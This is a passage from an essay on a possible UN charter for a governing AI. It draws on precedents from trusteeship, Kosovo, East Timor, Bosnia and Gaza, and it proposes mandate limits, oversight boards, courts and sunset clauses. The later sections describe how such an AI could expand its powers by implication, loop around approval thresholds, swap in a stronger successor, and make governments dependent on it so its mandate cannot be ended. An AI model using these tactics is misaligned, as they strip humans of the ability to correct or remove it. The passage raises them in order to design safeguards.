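The Council has held a formal meeting on AI every year since 2023. Britain convened the first, in July 2023, on the opportunities and risks for peace and security. The United States convened another in December 2024, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to help set international guardrails, as Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024) reports. South Korea held the first open debate on AI in September 2025. Greece's prime minister said there that the Council should rise to "govern the age of AI" as it once had for nuclear weapons. Bengio warned governments against ceding sovereignty to AI companies "or the models they deploy", according to a transcript in United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

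In September 2026 France convened the first Security Council meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI spreads expertise that can be used in cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. This is the closest any government has come to the argument that an Article 39 finding would need. But it concerns dangerous uses of AI, so it supports controls on AI much better than it supports rule by an AI.

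None of the meetings up to 2025 produced a resolution, and the 2026 meeting does not appear to have produced one either. As of March 2026, the Council's only standalone text on technology was a non-binding presidential statement from October 2024, which Switzerland drafted. In it, the Council promised to take scientific developments into account more systematically. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI in December 2025. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the four took no direct position on how to govern AI because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

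The Council now has an informal group of experts on technology and security, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues. Six days later, Guterres asked the Council to work towards a common framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A formal AI body would be harder to create because the permanent members do not agree on one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* therefore recommends using existing tools and working out how AI relates to Article 39.

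The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 quickly, but the preparation had begun twelve years earlier. In January 1992, the Council's members met as heads of state and government and declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. The Council has not yet made a comparable declaration about AI.

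## Trust territories, Kosovo and East Timor as precedents

The Security Council has several times put outsiders in charge of a whole population. In Kosovo and East Timor, UN officials made the laws, appointed the judges and ran the police for people who had not elected them and could not dismiss them. A governing AI would hold a similar position over states, so these missions are the closest thing to a trial of the idea. The UN first took a role in this kind of rule in 1945, as the supervisor of a few colonies.

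### The trusteeship system

When the UN was founded, 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in territories dependent on colonial powers (United Nations, 2020). Chapters XII and XIII of the UN Charter created a trusteeship system for a few of these territories, mainly to prepare their inhabitants for self-government or independence. Eleven territories entered the system. Ten were former German colonies that the League of Nations had assigned to other states after the First World War, and the eleventh was Italian Somaliland.

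The Charter allowed the UN to govern a trust territory itself, but it never did. Seven member states did the governing, each under an agreement that set out its powers and duties. A Trusteeship Council, in which the administering states held half the seats, supervised them in four steps:

1. The administering state answered a long questionnaire in an annual report.
2. Inhabitants could send petitions, which the Council examined together with the administering state.
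3. The Council sent visiting missions, at times the administering state had agreed to.
4. The Council discussed what it had learned and made recommendations, which the administering state could ignore.

The Marshall Islands, a trust territory that the United States administered, show how weak UN supervision could be. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited atolls, and the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the United States went on testing there until 1958. The Security Council had the final say over the territory, and the United States could veto its decisions.

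South Africa refused to place South West Africa, now Namibia, under UN trusteeship, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the UN Charter did not oblige it to. Namibia became independent only in 1990.

Still, the system achieved its purpose. The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* records that all eleven territories became independent or joined a neighbouring state. The last was Palau, in the Pacific, where 68 percent of voters chose free association with the United States in 1993, with a Trusteeship Council mission observing, according to *Palau Compact implementation urged*. Palau became independent in October 1994, and the Council suspended its work a month later. But Ghana, Nigeria and dozens of other colonies outside the system became independent in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much the supervision contributed.

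The Trusteeship Council still formally exists. According to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council*, it can meet again whenever its members, the General Assembly or the Security Council ask it to. Reviving it to supervise a governing AI would conflict with Article 78 of the UN Charter, which bars trusteeship over any territory that has become a UN member. Nearly every territory a governing AI would rule belongs to a member, and the Charter's drafters thought trusteeship over members incompatible with the equality of states.

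### How the UN governed Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Yugoslavia gave in and agreed to withdraw its forces. On 10 June the UN Security Council welcomed that agreement in resolution 1244, which set up a NATO-led force and a civilian administration, the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). China abstained, and no member voted against.

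The resolution provided for an interim administration but did not specify who would pass laws. UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) gave the mission all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts. Bernard Kouchner, the Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General, would exercise this authority alone and could appoint or remove any official, including judges. He signed the regulation, the mission's first, on 25 July and made it effective from 10 June, so it also gave the mission legal authority for its first six weeks.

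Later laws were made the same way. The mission's lawyers drafted a regulation, UN lawyers in New York reviewed it, and the Special Representative signed it without a vote by any parliament. The mission published each regulation in Albanian, Serbian and English. If the versions differed, the English one prevailed, although few people in Kosovo spoke English.

This made it easy both to pass a bad law and to replace it. UNMIK's first regulation kept existing laws in force where they met human rights standards. Many Albanian judges refused to apply those laws because they associated them with a decade of Serbian repression. In December, *Regulation No. 1999/24* (1999) restored the law of March 1989, before Serbia ended Kosovo's autonomy.

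Kosovo's politicians wanted a share of power, and the mission gave it to them in stages. From January 2000 the three main Albanian leaders and a Serb were to sit on a council with four UN officials, but Kouchner kept all legislative and executive powers, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covers conflicts. UNMIK's *A Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government in Kosovo* (2001) then created an elected assembly and a government. The Special Representative could still dissolve the assembly and kept control of foreign relations and the appointment of judges.

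### Who could challenge the mission

Residents had no court in which to challenge a regulation they thought unlawful. In August 2000 the mission issued a regulation that made it immune from any legal process and protected its staff for everything they did in their official work. UN missions normally have such immunity because a host government might otherwise use its courts to harass them, but in Kosovo the mission itself was the government.

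The mission had also appointed an Ombudsperson, the Polish lawyer Marek Nowicki, to hear complaints about abuses of power. In 2001 he concluded that the immunity regulation violated human rights standards, because no democratic state that respects the rule of law gives itself total immunity. The following year he reported that the mission did not work on democratic principles or follow the rule of law. He could investigate, criticise and recommend, but he could not change a decision.

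A case from 2001 supports his view. In February a bomb killed Serbs travelling by bus into Kosovo, and British soldiers arrested three suspects. In March a panel of international judges appointed by the mission ordered their release. The next day the Special Representative, by then Hans Hækkerup of Denmark, kept them in custody by executive order, which he repeatedly renewed. He may have had good intelligence about the men, but no judge could test it. An official who can overrule a court whenever he thinks a case is serious enough is not really subject to that court.

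### The lead-poisoned camps

The worst known failure of UN rule in Kosovo involved displaced Roma families. In June 1999 ethnic Albanians burned down the Roma district of Mitrovica, a northern town. The UN refugee agency moved about 600 of the displaced residents to camps near a lead smelter and its waste heaps, where they were meant to stay for only weeks.

The mission knew of the danger early. In August 2000 it shut the smelter because of the pollution, and in November its medical consultant reported that people in the Roma camps had some of the highest lead levels in the area. Lead damages children's brains permanently. In 2004 the World Health Organization urged the mission to move young children and pregnant women out immediately. In 2006 many families moved to a former military base that was also close to the waste. Some were still living at these sites in 2010.

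The families' search for a remedy took ten years:

- In 2006 they asked the UN for compensation. The same year the mission created a Human Rights Advisory Panel of three independent lawyers, whose opinions it could reject.
- In 2008 the families complained to the Panel.
- In 2009 the mission changed the Panel's rules to exclude complaints that the UN's own claims procedure might settle. The Panel had to put the case aside.
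- In 2011 the UN refused the compensation claims. It argued that they amounted to a review of how the mission had carried out its mandate, which was exactly what the families wanted.
- The Panel reopened the case in 2012 and gave its opinion in February 2016.

It found that the mission had violated the families' right to life and the ban on inhuman treatment, and had discriminated against them. It recommended a public apology and compensation. In 2017 the Secretary-General expressed regret and announced a voluntary trust fund for projects in the affected communities, with no payments to individual victims. The families could not get a remedy from the European Court of Human Rights either, because in *Behrami* the court had declined to hear complaints about the UN's conduct in Kosovo.

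The mission had the consultant's report for years, but it kept putting other priorities ahead of resettling an unpopular minority. Supporters of a governing AI could fairly say that it would have connected the smelter, the medical report and the children without a meeting, and moved the families in the first week. But a more capable administrator would still have priorities, and people who ranked low among them would need someone with the power to overrule it.

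### A mandate without an end date

Resolution 1244 set up UNMIK for twelve months, to continue after that unless the Council decided otherwise. It left open whether Kosovo would become independent or remain part of Serbia. In the early 2000s the UN refused to discuss Kosovo's status until Kosovo had met a list of standards in areas such as courts, minority rights and economic reform. *Imagining Gaza, Thinking Kosovo* (Qerimi 2026) describes how the standards multiplied while people lost patience. In 2005 the UN envoy Kai Eide concluded that talks on status could not be delayed any longer.

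His successor in the process, Martti Ahtisaari, proposed independence under international supervision in 2007. Russia opposed the plan, and the Council never adopted it. Kosovo declared independence anyway in 2008, and the supervision ended in 2012. Qerimi judges that the Kosovo model "is not perfect, but it has worked". He served on Kosovo's legal team at the International Court of Justice, and a Serbian lawyer would probably describe the same events as the loss of a province under UN protection.

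UNMIK still exists, although Kosovo's own police, courts and ministries now run the country. BISI's *UNMIK's Diminished Role* describes a mission reduced to monitoring, reporting and building trust between communities. According to Security Council Report's *Kosovo Briefing* (2026), UNMIK is the only peace operation the Council routinely discusses that has an open-ended mandate. The United States, which had pushed for international rule in 1999, called it a "bloated peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers" in October 2025. A year later, the United States asked the Council to close the mission, and Russia and China objected, according to Sufaj's *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026).

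The reverse veto has kept UNMIK in place, and the mission's supporters and critics have switched sides. Serbia, which lost the territory, now defends the mission, while Kosovo's government, which developed under it, wants it to end. In April 2026 Serbia's foreign minister called UNMIK a "key guarantee of peace" and Kosovo's declared its mandate "completed", according to Global Issues' *Kosovo mission head warns 'mistrust' threatens post-election stability* (2026). A country that votes for a governing AI's charter because it expects to like the rulings could quickly come to oppose them. An unwanted UNMIK does little harm because it no longer has much power, but a governing AI with an open-ended mandate would keep its powers.

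### East Timor

The UN governed East Timor over roughly the same period with a much clearer purpose. Indonesia had occupied the territory since 1975. In a UN-run vote in August 1999, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia and so chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's buildings. International pressure led Indonesia to accept an Australian-led force, and it gave up its claim to the territory in October.

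On 25 October the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1272, which created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET). Unlike the Kosovo resolution, it expressly gave the mission all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice. These powers went to Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official who had briefly run the Kosovo mission before Kouchner.

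*The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000) compares the UN's position to that of a pre-constitutional monarch. Its author, Jarat Chopra, ran UNTAET's district administration until he resigned in March 2000. The mission consulted a council of eleven Timorese and four UN officials, but the council could only advise. Timorese leaders had fought or campaigned for independence for 24 years and saw little reason to ask foreigners for permission to run their own country.

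UNTAET handed over power in steps. In July 2000 it formed a cabinet with four Timorese and four international members, and a larger, all-Timorese council soon replaced the earlier council. Timorese cabinet members still complained that they had titles without authority, and in December they threatened to resign. Voters elected a constituent assembly in August 2001 and chose Xanana Gusmão, the former resistance leader, as president in April 2002. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002, and the mission closed.

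| | Kosovo (UNMIK) | East Timor (UNTAET) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 2 million | About 800,000 |
| Duration | June 1999 to the present, but with few governing functions since 2008 | October 1999 to May 2002 |
| Staff | At its height about 4,500 international police and over 1,000 other international staff, beside a separate NATO-led force of up to 50,000 | Up to 8,950 soldiers, 200 military observers and 1,640 police, plus civilian staff |
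| Cost | About $400 million a year at first, about a tenth of that in the 2020s | Over $500 million a year |
| End state named at the start | None | Independence |

Most of the money spent on governing East Timor paid for the UN mission itself. Vieira de Mello complained in 2000 that UNTAET cost $692 million while East Timor's whole budget was a little over $59 million. At roughly $600 per inhabitant, governing eight billion people this way would cost about $5 trillion a year. An AI might do the same work far more cheaply, and it could speak every language and read every petition. UN administrators often left after a year or less, just as they were beginning to understand the place.

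UNTAET is usually considered a success, with some justification, but the institutions it built were fragile. Its 31 months were enough to hold elections and write a constitution, but not to build a reliable police force. In 2006, fighting between parts of the army and police drove about 150,000 people from their homes, and the UN sent a new mission that stayed until 2012.

### A treaty-based administrator in Bosnia

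Bosnia is the best example of a treaty that gave an outsider authority over a UN member. The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created a High Representative to coordinate civilian work and gave him final authority to interpret the civilian part of the agreement. The agreement did not explicitly give him the power to make laws.

In December 1997 the High Representative announced that he would use his authority to interpret the peace agreement to issue binding decisions. The governments and organisations overseeing the peace welcomed this at a meeting in Bonn. High Representatives have since imposed laws and dismissed elected officials. In June 2004 one of them, Paddy Ashdown, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day. The powers still had force in 2025, when Bosnian courts convicted the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik of defying a High Representative's decisions.

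None of this required any state to ratify an amendment. The High Representative read his mandate broadly, his sponsors approved, and Bosnia could not stop them. Many of the decisions were useful. One gave the country common licence plates, so people could drive through the other side's territory without revealing their ethnicity. A governing AI would also find gaps in its charter and good reasons to fill them. If it had final authority to interpret the charter, it could expand its own powers without breaking any rule.

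### Gaza and the Board of Peace

The most recent mandate went to a body outside the UN. On 17 November 2025 the UN Security Council's resolution 2803 (2025) endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza. It welcomed a "Board of Peace" as a transitional administration with its own international legal personality. Under the annexed plan, Trump chairs the Board. Its main terms are:

- The Board supervises a committee of Palestinian experts, who run Gaza's public services from day to day.
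- The Board also directs reconstruction and may take on any additional tasks that the plan requires.
- States working with the Board may form an International Stabilization Force, which can use "all necessary measures" to carry out its mandate.
- The Board reports to the Council in writing every six months.
- The authorisation ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts again.

Thirteen Security Council members voted for Resolution 2803, while China and Russia abstained rather than use their vetoes. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) records China's complaint that the text was vague about the structure and composition of the Board and the force, and Russia's fear that the resolution would become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025) explains that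 the United States kept the consultations short and got eight Arab and Muslim-majority states to support the draft, after which hesitant members did not want to endanger the ceasefire.

Lawyers disagree about whether Resolution 2803 falls under Chapter VII, because it omits the Council's usual statement that it is acting under that chapter. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from the Israeli research institute JCFA, concludes that the resolution's obligations are politically strong but not legally binding. Chatham House thinks that on balance the Council did use Chapter VII, since it found a threat to regional peace and authorised force, which only Chapter VII allows. It considers the ambiguity a deliberate concession to a country in the region that did not want a clear precedent. A charter for a governing AI could easily end up with similar wording, leaving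 it uncertain whether states had to obey.

The Board is supervised even less than the UN mission in Kosovo was. ASIL's *The Security Council as Architect?* notes that UNMIK and UNTAET were UN bodies that answered to the Secretary-General and the Council. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) objects that the Council lent its authority to a body it did not create, does not staff and cannot review. Trump chairs the Board in a personal capacity and for an indefinite term, so its leadership need not change when the American government does. Janelle Diller argues in The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026) that it is unsettled who would be legally responsible for any harm the Board caused.

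Free Malaysia Today's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs pilot force* (2026) reports that the Board's charter does not limit its role to Gaza, which has raised fears that Trump wants a rival to the UN. The analysis in Arab Center Washington DC's *International Law and the Trump Board of Peace Charter* implies that the Board could not lawfully govern anywhere else without the consent of the state concerned or a new UN mandate. But an organisation created for one emergency could plausibly look for others.

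The Board has hardly governed, despite its powers on paper. Its first report, in May 2026, acknowledged that the plan had stalled over the disarmament of Hamas. *Board of Peace Chief Blasts Israel For Ignoring Gaza Truce* (Anzalone, 2026) recounts that Trump announced an agreement on disarmament in late July, but Israel rejected the Board's plan. The second report, on 17 November, said that Israel still had not let the Palestinian committee into Gaza or taken the decisions needed to deploy a police force (Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*). That week a source close to the Board threatened to return Gaza's oversight to the UN, according to i24NEWS's *Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN* (2026).

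At the end of November Israel agreed to admit an "initial pilot" of the stabilisation force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda, but set no date. Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026) reports that on 30 November the American ambassador was still urging Israel to let the committee in. Because Israel controlled access to the territory, it could still keep out an administration that its closest ally had designed and chaired, a year after the vote.

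### What Chesterman and Wilde make of the record

Simon Chesterman, who later wrote about the legal status of AI, called these missions a form of benevolent autocracy in *You, the People* (2004) and examined whether they could produce legitimate self-government. He thought it misleading to tell local people that they "owned" a mission, since nobody would have sent one if local people could have taken charge themselves. He wanted the UN to be frank about who held power, accept some accountability for using it, and make clear how and when it would hand power over.

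Ralph Wilde is more suspicious of international administration. In *International Territorial Administration* (2008) he groups Kosovo and East Timor with colonial rule and trusteeship, because in each case outsiders govern people whom they judge unable to govern themselves properly. Being international does not make an administrator selfless. States had already rejected that judgment as a reason for outside rule in 1960, when the General Assembly declared that a lack of preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

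The case for a governing AI resembles the argument that Wilde criticises. Its supporters think states cannot manage superintelligence safely by themselves and need a wiser authority, at least for a time. They may be right about the danger, but colonial governments also believed they knew better, and the people they ruled had no way to make them reconsider.

The record supports Chesterman on accountability. UNMIK had full powers within weeks, but its Ombudsperson didn't begin work until late 2000, and the Advisory Panel wasn't set up until 2006. The panel gave its opinion on the poisoned families almost seventeen years after the mission began. By then the children in the camps had grown up, and the mission had handed most of its work to others.

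The Security Council quickly gave the missions in Kosovo and East Timor full powers because no permanent member objected and the state holding each territory had given up control. Yugoslavia had just lost a war, and Indonesia had agreed to leave. The Council acted just as quickly on Gaza, but Israel had not given up control, and the mandate was largely not carried out. None of these cases shows that the Council could impose a ruler on a strong state that had changed its mind.

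It is harder to judge how much a clear end state helps. East Timor's transition had one and was much shorter than Kosovo's, which did not. Somaliland, the only trust territory with a date for independence from the start, became independent in 1960, a few months before its ten-year deadline. But the permanent members agreed about East Timor's future but not Kosovo's. Their disagreement over Kosovo explains both why resolution 1244 named no end state and why the mission is still there, so a clearer text might not have helped, even if the Council could have adopted one.

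### When the ruler is stronger than its sponsors

The administrators in all these cases were weaker than the states behind them. UNMIK depended on governments for its budget, its police and NATO's soldiers. Kouchner had legal immunity from the people he governed, but the governments that sent him could have stopped paying and recalled the troops within days if he had tried to make himself Kosovo's permanent ruler.

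The people he governed also had some leverage. Albanian judges forced a change in the law by refusing to apply the old one, and Timorese ministers could put pressure on UNTAET by threatening to resign. Neither group had any formal power to overrule the missions, but the missions could not run the territories without them.

A governing AI would rule the governments that sponsored it. If it also ran its own datacentres and could enforce its decisions by machine, those governments could not stop it by withholding money or cooperation. UN administrators were checked mostly by their dependence on other people, and such an AI would largely lack that check. Its charter would then have to rely on the same kind of formal safeguards that failed the families in Mitrovica. An AI that depended on national officials to carry out its rulings would be closer to Kouchner's position, and the precedents would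 be more relevant to it.

An AI could have one advantage over a human administrator such as Kouchner, whose mind nobody could inspect before appointing him. Developers may one day be able to inspect an AI's mind, but they can't yet do so reliably.

It is also unclear how the AI's rule would end. East Timor had an elected government ready to take over. Under a charter, power would return to the same states that had thought themselves unfit to hold it, so somebody would have to decide when they had become fit. In Kosovo, the UN set that test and kept adding to it. Chatham House notes that in Gaza, the United States, the Board and to some extent Israel seem to be the ones who judge whether the Palestinian Authority has reformed enough to return. If a governing AI judged whether its own successors were ready, it could keep finding, perhaps sincerely, that they were not.

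## Setting the scope and limits of the mandate

Resolution 1244 did not specify who would make laws in Kosovo, and within seven weeks UN officials had given themselves that power. The drafters of a charter for a governing AI would want to define its powers much more tightly, starting with the kind of authority it holds.

### Four kinds of authority

If governments suspected one state of training a rival superintelligence at a hidden site, an AI that could only advise would report its findings and let the governments decide how to respond. States could easily accept such an AI because they could ignore its advice, but for the same reason it would do little to reassure a frightened rival state.

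An AI with authority to settle disputes could give a binding ruling once one state complained about another. States are wary of binding rulings even from human judges. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction in advance. The United States accepted binding trade rulings when the World Trade Organization opened in 1995. It later complained that the appeal judges were inventing obligations, and it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that regretted its consent to an AI judge could not disable it this way. An AI judge would also have to wait for a complaint, so it could not rule on a site that other states didn't know existed.

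An AI could instead enforce a single rule, such as a ban on any other superintelligence, and look for violations itself. Even one rule can require broad controls, as the prohibition drafted by Scher and colleagues shows. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². But the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a run that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty was signed would need fewer than 10²² a little over four years later, and would no longer require approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

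A mandate to govern generally would avoid arguments about the limits of the rule and let the AI respond to unforeseen dangers. But states that ratified it could not know what they had agreed to, and most of what it would cover, such as schools and pensions, has little to do with the danger that justifies a charter. At a minimum, an AI would have to enforce one rule to relieve states' fear that others are secretly cheating, and even that is a large task.

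### How listed powers grow

Drafters can list the AI's powers or write a general clause that sets a goal and grants whatever powers the goal requires. The European Union has a list. Under the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the EU treaty's *Common Provisions*, the Union may use only the powers its members have given it, and the members keep the rest.

In practice, a list of powers can work like a general clause, because courts infer powers that it doesn't mention. In September 1948 gunmen killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an attack. The UN Charter did not mention such claims. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered* (1949), the judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and by eleven votes to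 four that it could also claim on the victim's behalf. They reasoned that the UN sends its agents on dangerous missions, and that agents who relied on their own governments for protection would not be independent. The UN therefore needed the power to protect them, and held it "by necessary implication". Judge Green Hackworth dissented, arguing that an implied power must derive from one the members had expressly granted.

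The majority's reasoning could justify giving a governing AI powers far beyond those stated in its charter. Suppose the charter lets it inspect datacentres. Hackers attack its inspection equipment, so it needs the power to defend that equipment. Defence works better with warning, so it needs to monitor likely attackers, who could be anywhere. Each step is about as reasonable as the Court's, but together they give an AI created to inspect datacentres the powers of an intelligence service.

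EUR-Lex's *Implied powers* describes a similar step by the EU's court in a case about road transport. The court held that because the Community could make transport rules for its members, it could also negotiate transport agreements with other countries. The Community's role in environmental policy grew even more. The founding treaty of 1957 gave it no power over the environment, but after a summit in 1972 it began adopting environmental programmes and laws. Some of them relied on a clause for cases where the treaty set an objective but gave no power to reach it. According to *Towards an ever greener Union?*, the court established the Community's environmental competence in a 1985 case. Member states added the environment to the treaty only with the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987. Budai (2023) therefore rejects the idea that the Act introduced environmental policy.

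*Competence Categories and Control* attributes the growth of EU powers to the interaction of treaty revisions, legislation that governments and later the European Parliament accepted, court rulings and decisions by the EU's institutions. Governments consented to much of this growth, so it would be unfair to call it a power grab. With a governing AI, however, the same system might propose a new power, supply the evidence for it and advise the governments voting on it.

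The EU's clause for missing powers, now Article 352, is hard to use. The European Commission must propose the measure, the Parliament must consent and the member governments must agree unanimously. The clause does not cover foreign and security policy. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court also ruled that the German government may not vote for such a measure until the national legislature has approved it by law. A charter could copy this arrangement, as long as only governments, and not the AI, could propose a new power.

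Drafters could also limit the AI to powers that the charter "expressly" grants. The word can matter. The first American constitution reserved to the states every power not "expressly" delegated to Congress. The Tenth Amendment to the present constitution omits the word, and the Supreme Court pointed to that omission in 1819 when it upheld Congress's implied power to create a bank. The disadvantage of requiring express grants is that the AI would have to stop and ask whenever its work needed a power the drafters had forgotten to list.

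### What the AI may not touch

A power over computing can reach almost anything, so the charter also needs a list of exclusions. It could borrow some wording from EU law to exclude domestic government. The University of Wrocław's *EU Competences* (2022) explains that the Union must respect its members' national identities, constitutional structures and essential state functions. The charter could be more specific and exclude elections, taxes, courts and policing by name.

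The list of powers and the list of exclusions will overlap. For example, a secret training run inside a police ministry falls under both. Giving the exclusions priority would leave every government a place to hide a project, while giving the powers priority would let the AI override the exclusions whenever it needed to. A reasonable compromise would let inspectors look anywhere but let the AI give orders only about chips and training runs.

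The AI should not be able to change its own charter, including the definitions. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if delay would be dangerous, the director of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. The director is a person whom the United States and China can recall. A governing AI with the same power could extend its authority from datacentres to laptops without amending any article. The AI should also be unable to change its model specification. In Forethought's draft treaty, limits on the specification are a major decision for governments, and one suggested limit would keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

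The use of force is the exclusion Washington and Beijing would be most likely to demand, because their leaders affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, they reportedly extended the principle to other military decisions. The charter should define force by its effects. Otherwise, an AI that could not order an air strike on a datacentre might still destroy its chips by switching off the cooling system.

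### Checks on the powers that remain

A human board should approve the most serious acts. Forethought's list of major decisions is a good starting point. It includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the treaty and deciding that a country is not in good standing, which cuts the country off from AI-related trade. If the board has only a veto, an act stands until someone objects, so a divided or deceived board lets through an act that it would block if prior approval were required. Scher and colleagues give each council member a veto over the technical body, which allows the body to work quickly, but prior approval would be safer for anything that nobody could undo.

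A court should be able to annul the AI's decisions and should have final authority to interpret its charter. SIEPS's *Spillover or Activist Leapfrogging* (2007) observes that the EU's court sets the limits of the Community's powers when it interprets the treaty articles behind contested measures. The court has often interpreted those powers generously, but the institutions that use them do not define them, unlike the High Representative in Bosnia, who defined his own. Judges in a case against a governing AI would need technical advisers who did not depend on it. They would also need the power to suspend an order while they reviewed it, because a later judgment would be of little use to a company that had already lost its chips.

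The AI should publish the reasons for its actions. Peters's *Power, Procedures and Periphery* discusses Devika Hovell's argument that the Security Council is a trustee for the international community and so must inform, consult, give reasons and account for its actions. A charter could base the content of the AI's reasons on a draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, a state that takes forceful action against an illegal AI project must publicly explain its purpose, identify the targets, state what would end the action and promise to stop at that point. If the AI published a similar statement, outsiders could compare its stated targets and end conditions with what happened, even if they could not tell whether its stated purpose was the real one.

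Emergency powers need short time limits. In the same draft, the director's urgent changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. The charter would have to prevent the AI from declaring a new emergency on the same facts when the thirty days end. A superintelligence could do a great deal in that time, so it should take only emergency measures that the board can reverse.

Individuals also need a right to complain, since the rule would restrict what researchers may study. The UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) had its powers for years before it had a complaints panel, so a charter should withhold the AI's powers until a complaints body with authority to award compensation has opened.

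### How the mandate ends

A mandate can have a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless members vote to renew it, or it can stand until they vote to repeal it. In the Security Council, a single permanent member could end a mandate with a sunset clause by vetoing its renewal, or keep a standing mandate in force by vetoing its repeal, which is known as a reverse veto.

The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed renewal every year. In March 2024 Russia proposed a yearly time limit for the sanctions too, according to Security Council Report (2024). Most members opposed such changes, and Russia then vetoed the panel's renewal. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) treats the veto as part of an effort to dismantle the sanctions. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained legally in force. If a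 charter gave the AI a standing mandate but required its human supervisors to seek renewal, one veto could remove the supervisors and leave the AI in power. The charter should instead put the expiry date on the AI's powers, and those powers should lapse at once if the supervising body closes.

Sunset clauses give a state with a veto a chance to bargain at every renewal. In 2014 the UN Security Council authorised aid convoys into Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Under pressure from Russia, it had cut the number to one by 2020, and the authorisation lapsed in 2023 after another Russian veto. A permanent member could shrink an AI's mandate in the same way, perhaps starting with inspections of its own datacentres.

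The 2015 Iran resolution offers a way around the veto. It contained what Galbraith (2021) calls a "trigger termination", which let any one of the seven countries that had negotiated the deal end part of the resolution without the Council's agreement. A similar trigger would let one worried government end an AI's mandate, but that government could also threaten to use it unless the AI ruled in its favour. If seven governments each had an independent 5 percent chance of using the trigger in a given year, the mandate would have about a 30 percent chance of ending in the first year. Requiring two or three governments to act together would make the mandate more stable, though the voting rules would have to set the right number.

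Forethought's interim arrangement resembles a sunset clause, except that its deadline is for agreeing new terms rather than ending the old ones. The deadline is five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The precedent is Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States got a quick agreement in 1964 by accepting that it would have to renegotiate. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. Talks on permanent terms opened in 1969, and the resulting agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US share at 40 percent and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

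So a leading power can honour a promise to renegotiate, even when the new terms are worse for it. But a worldwide satellite network needed ground stations in other countries, which gave those countries some bargaining power. Five years after AGI, a project that already had a superintelligence might not need anything from anyone else. Forethought's draft also sets no consequence for missing the deadline. If the interim terms simply continued, whoever benefited from them would have a reason to prolong the talks. A charter should therefore provide that the AI's powers end on the deadline if there is no new agreement.

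### A sample clause and three loopholes

A mandate to enforce one rule might read, in plain words:

> The System shall prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. For this purpose it may inspect any datacentre and order the operator to stop a training run. It may not use force, amend this charter or interfere in a state's domestic government. Any order that lasts more than 30 days needs the Board's approval. The mandate ends after ten years unless the parties vote to renew it.

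A capable system could obey every word of this and still defeat its purpose.

If the Board votes only on orders that last more than 30 days, the AI could shut down a harmless medical project without a vote by issuing repeated 30-day orders with an hour between them. To prevent this, the mandate can require the Board's approval once an operator has spent a total of more than 30 days under orders in the past year.

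The AI could train a far more capable version of itself and treat it as the same System. On that reading, nobody would have built "another" superintelligence, yet states would live under one they had never examined. The charter could prevent this by defining the System as a particular set of weights and requiring the parties to approve any change to them. But waiting for approval could slow the AI's improvement, and it may then fall behind the rivals it is supposed to stop.

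Governments could come to depend on the AI too much to end its mandate. Suppose it offers to run electricity grids, payment systems and hospitals for free. Governments accept one by one, and ten years later none of them dares to vote against renewal. The AI has not interfered in domestic government, because every government invited it in. The remedy is to forbid the AI any work outside paragraph 2, and to require states to run their datacentre controls without it for a trial period before each renewal vote. Whether anyone could technically make the AI stop is a separate problem.

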